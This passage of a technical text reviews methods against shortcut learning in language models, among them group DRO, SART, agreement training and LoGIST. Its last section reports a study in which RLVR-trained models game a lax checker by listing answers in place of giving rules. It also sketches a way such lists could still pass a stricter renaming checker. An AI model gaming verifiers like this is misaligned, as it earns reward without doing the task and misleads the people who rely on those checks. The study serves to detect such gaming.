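Another approach is to change how much each training item counts. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training data into subpopulations and minimises the average loss on the worst one:

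$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on subpopulation $g$. In the invented dataset with 900 questions where the cue word is right and 100 counterexamples, ordinary training leaves a loss of 2.303 on the counterexamples, and group DRO looks only at that figure. If the model has nothing but the cue to go on, the best it can do is ignore it, which gives a loss of 0.693 on both subpopulations.

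A model can lower its loss on the counterexamples by memorising them instead of giving up the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues found that plain group DRO fails on large networks because these networks fit the training data perfectly, so even the worst group has almost no training loss. When they combined group DRO with early stopping or a stronger penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on a natural language inference task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

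Group DRO requires the developer to know the cue and label every training item accordingly. A method called "just train twice" uses an initial model's errors instead of these labels. It trains that model briefly, then gives the items the model gets wrong more weight in a second round of training. If the initial model follows the cue word, its errors are the 100 counterexamples. Counting each of them nine times gives them the same total weight as the 900 ordinary questions, so the cue no longer predicts the answer. But the errors are a poor substitute for labels if the initial model has already memorised the counterexamples, or if many of its errors are on hard or mislabelled questions.

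Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't have to mean higher group-level accuracy. Take 100 pairs in which the cue helps on the original question and misleads on the edited one:

| | Originals | Edited questions | Worst-group accuracy | Group-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 90% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After reweighting | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50–75% |

Before reweighting, whenever the model solves the edited question in a pair, it also solves the original. Afterwards, its errors on the two types of question may fall in different pairs. If those errors are independent, the model solves both questions in 56% of the pairs, fewer than before, even though its worst-group accuracy has risen by 15 points. Reweighting balances accuracy between large subpopulations but does not encourage the model to solve both questions in a pair. The difference between group accuracy and pair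 accuracy is unimportant only when the model is very accurate on both types. A model that gets at least 95% of each type right must solve both questions in at least 90% of the pairs.

### Finding shortcut items from their gradients

In 2026, Cao and colleagues proposed a method called SART that looks for shortcut items by their gradients. An item's gradient describes how each parameter would have to change to reduce the loss on that item. SART compares it with the average gradient on a small validation set. If the two point in different directions, learning the training item probably doesn't help with the validation items. SART also measures how much of the gradient comes from the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning before it. With $A$ for the alignment and $R$ for the answer's share, the item's score and weight are

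$$S=\max(0,\,0.3-A)+\max(0,\,R-0.5),\qquad w=e^{-3S},$$

using the settings that Cao and colleagues selected. An item with an alignment of −0.1 and an answer share of 0.7 has a score of 0.6, so it counts for about 17% of its normal weight. SART then also removes part of the gradient itself.

These are average results on the three artificial tasks that Cao and colleagues also used to test filtering:

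| Method | Reported accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Just train twice | 67.9% | 19.0% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

SART had an advantage that makes this comparison hard to interpret. Many of the training labels follow the shortcut even where it is wrong, but all 500 validation items follow the true rule. SART uses these validation items throughout training to identify reliable training items, while ordinary fine-tuning doesn't learn from them. A useful additional baseline would be a model simply trained on those 500 items.

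The figures also need checking. Cao and colleagues describe the first column as accuracy on items where the shortcut gives the right answer. On their arithmetic task, the model with ordinary fine-tuning scored only 3.2% on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so it followed the shortcut almost every time. It should then have scored close to 100% in the first column, but the reported figure is 77.6%. Their search over settings also gives 87.6% and 74.2% for the same settings that produced the headline scores of 92.5% and 87.9%.

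SART also takes a questionable step when the alignment is below 0.3, removing the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense if the alignment is negative, because that part would make the model worse on the validation items, but if the alignment is 0.2, the removed part would have made the model better on them.

Unlike agreement training, SART depends on the correct answers for the validation set. The model in these experiments had only 3.2 million parameters and was trained on only 2,000 items per task. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large language model or raises group-level accuracy.

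### Training for agreement between wordings

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, train a model to agree with itself without using any correct answers. They put each question into between 4 and 15 prompt templates and take the answer that the model gives in more than half of them. If $c^\star$ is that majority answer and $x_v$ is the question in template $v$, the main part of the loss is

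$$-\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln p(c^\star\mid x_v).$$

The first part of the loss is the usual fine-tuning loss, with the majority answer in place of the correct one. The second part pulls less confident predictions towards more confident ones. The loss leaves out questions without a majority answer.

Averaged over 11 datasets, the method raised the agreement of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by 11.6 points and its F1 score by 8.9. Agreement here is the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer. The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

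| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 50.9 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 70.3 |
| ANLI, first part | 52.3 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 58.4 |
| CB (a small inference dataset) | 46.7 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 74.3 | 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

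On HellaSwag and ANLI, agreement training evidently spread correct answers from some templates to others. On the last three datasets, agreement rose, but F1 either fell or barely changed. Hejabi and colleagues found that the majority answers were least reliable on these three datasets.

The loss rewards agreement between versions of a question, whether or not the answer is correct. If the model chooses the holiday answer in five of seven versions of the cowboy riddle and the horse in the other two, training pushes those two towards the holiday answer. The templates also change only the wording around a question and its answer options. A misleading cue inside the question therefore appears in every version, and a model that follows it will confidently choose the wrong answer in most of them. Developers can avoid this by training on correct labels as well as agreement. Hejabi and colleagues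 describe an earlier supervised method that trains on the correct answer to both an original and a reworded question while also penalising differences between the two predictions. That loss still heavily penalises two identical wrong answers.

### Training for invariance to logical form

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use correct answers and encode the equivalence of different wordings in the input. Their system, LoGIST, converts each logic problem into a decision diagram, a flow chart that checks facts in a fixed order and ends in true or false. Logically equivalent problems over the same facts produce the same diagram. A separate network turns the diagram into a vector, which the language model can use while it reads the problem.

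The training problems contained only "if... then" rules. The test used 900 further problems and versions of them with rules rewritten in logically equivalent ways, such as "not A, or B" for "if A, then B". The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture of all the rewrites. The last column gives the group-level accuracy consistent with the other three, where a group is an original problem and its rewritten version. This assumes that all the scores come from the same runs.

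| Training | Changed answers | Original | Rewritten | Possible group-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.0% | 68.3% | 63.5% | 56.4–63.5% |
| SFT with LoGIST | 15.8% | 69.3% | 65.1% | 59.3–65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 71.0% | 61.8% | 51.1–61.8% |
| PPO with LoGIST | 13.9% | 70.8% | 64.2% | 60.6–64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% | 70.2% | 62.7% | 47.9–62.7% |
| GRPO with LoGIST | 16.6% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 61.6–66.8% |

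With both PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms, LoGIST more than halved the share of answers that changed, but accuracy on the rewritten problems rose by only 2.4 and 4.1 points. Group-level accuracy probably rose as well, although the possible ranges overlap.

The model trained with GRPO alone changed its answer almost twice as often as the one trained with SFT alone, even though their accuracies on the rewritten problems were within a point of each other. Evidently, a model rewarded for correct answers one problem at a time can still be very inconsistent.

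Part of LoGIST's consistency comes from software that recognises equivalent problems before the language model sees them. Access to the diagram isn't enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues wrote it out as text in the prompt, the SFT model's share of changed answers rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. LoGIST also improved accuracy on FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems, from 62.1% to 65.0% with GRPO. All the rewrites in the main experiment preserve the answer, so they don't test whether the model responds properly to a small edit that changes the answer.

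A developer who knows the cue can stop it from changing a model's answers without retraining the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create a version of each input for every value of the cue and average the model's predictions, so the result is the same whichever value the original input contains. In one test, models graded solutions to mathematics problems. The inputs included an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct", that strongly predicted the grade in training and pointed the opposite way in the test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, six models fine-tuned only on the grades averaged 0.08. Averaging over the possible opinions raised this to 0.68, compared with 0.79 for models fine-tuned on balanced data. The averaged prediction can still be wrong, and the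 method does not address cues that nobody has identified.

### Checkers that accept a list of answers

In RLVR, the checker determines which shortcuts earn reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic problems about trains. The model is given a description of several trains and their cars, is told which trains go east, and must write a rule that explains why. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east.

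An ordinary checker applies the model's output to the given trains and compares the results with the known directions, so it also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which lists the answers without giving a pattern. Helff and colleagues built a stricter checker that renames all the trains and cars before applying the output. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because no train is called train 0 anymore. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check and fails the stricter one.

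One experiment tested whether the checker causes the shortcut by training two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for about 500 steps. The copies differed only in whether an ordinary or a stricter checker supplied the reward. Each copy was scored with both checkers on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the copy trained with the stricter checker, the difference stayed near zero.

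This is strong evidence that training with the ordinary checker caused the model to list answers, since everything else was the same. But it comes from one model and one type of problem, and Helff and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ for larger models or other kinds of reasoning.

They also tested existing models on 1,000 problems at four levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the results. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so the entries for them are presumptions.

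| Model | RLVR | True rules found, hardest 250 problems | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 | 0 |
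| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest problems, the ordinary checker would give GPT-5 nano a score of about 77%, although the model found a true rule only 3% of the time.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models without RLVR used it, but two models with RLVR, OLMo-3 32B and its 7-billion-parameter version, didn't use it either. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR than OLMo-3, used it 13 times. So RLVR may be necessary for this shortcut but isn't sufficient. They also suggest that optimisation may encourage models to hide the shortcut, because some outputs put the list inside something that looks like a rule. A simpler explanation is that the models were prompted for a rule and kept to that format.

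The stricter checker works much like a group of two questions, except that the model only has to answer once. In the train problems, the model writes a single rule and the checker also applies it to a renamed problem, so a good rule earns its reward as easily as before. In a mathematics benchmark such as VAR-MATH, the model has to solve each version separately. If it solves each of five versions 30% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it solves all five only 0.2% of the time, so it would almost never earn a reward that requires solving the whole group.

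Renaming catches only lists that use names. A model could instead list the given eastbound trains by their cars, for example "a train with a short red car followed by two long blue ones, or a train with...". This list would pass because renaming leaves colours and lengths unchanged. A checker could catch such a list by applying the output to new trains that follow the same rule.
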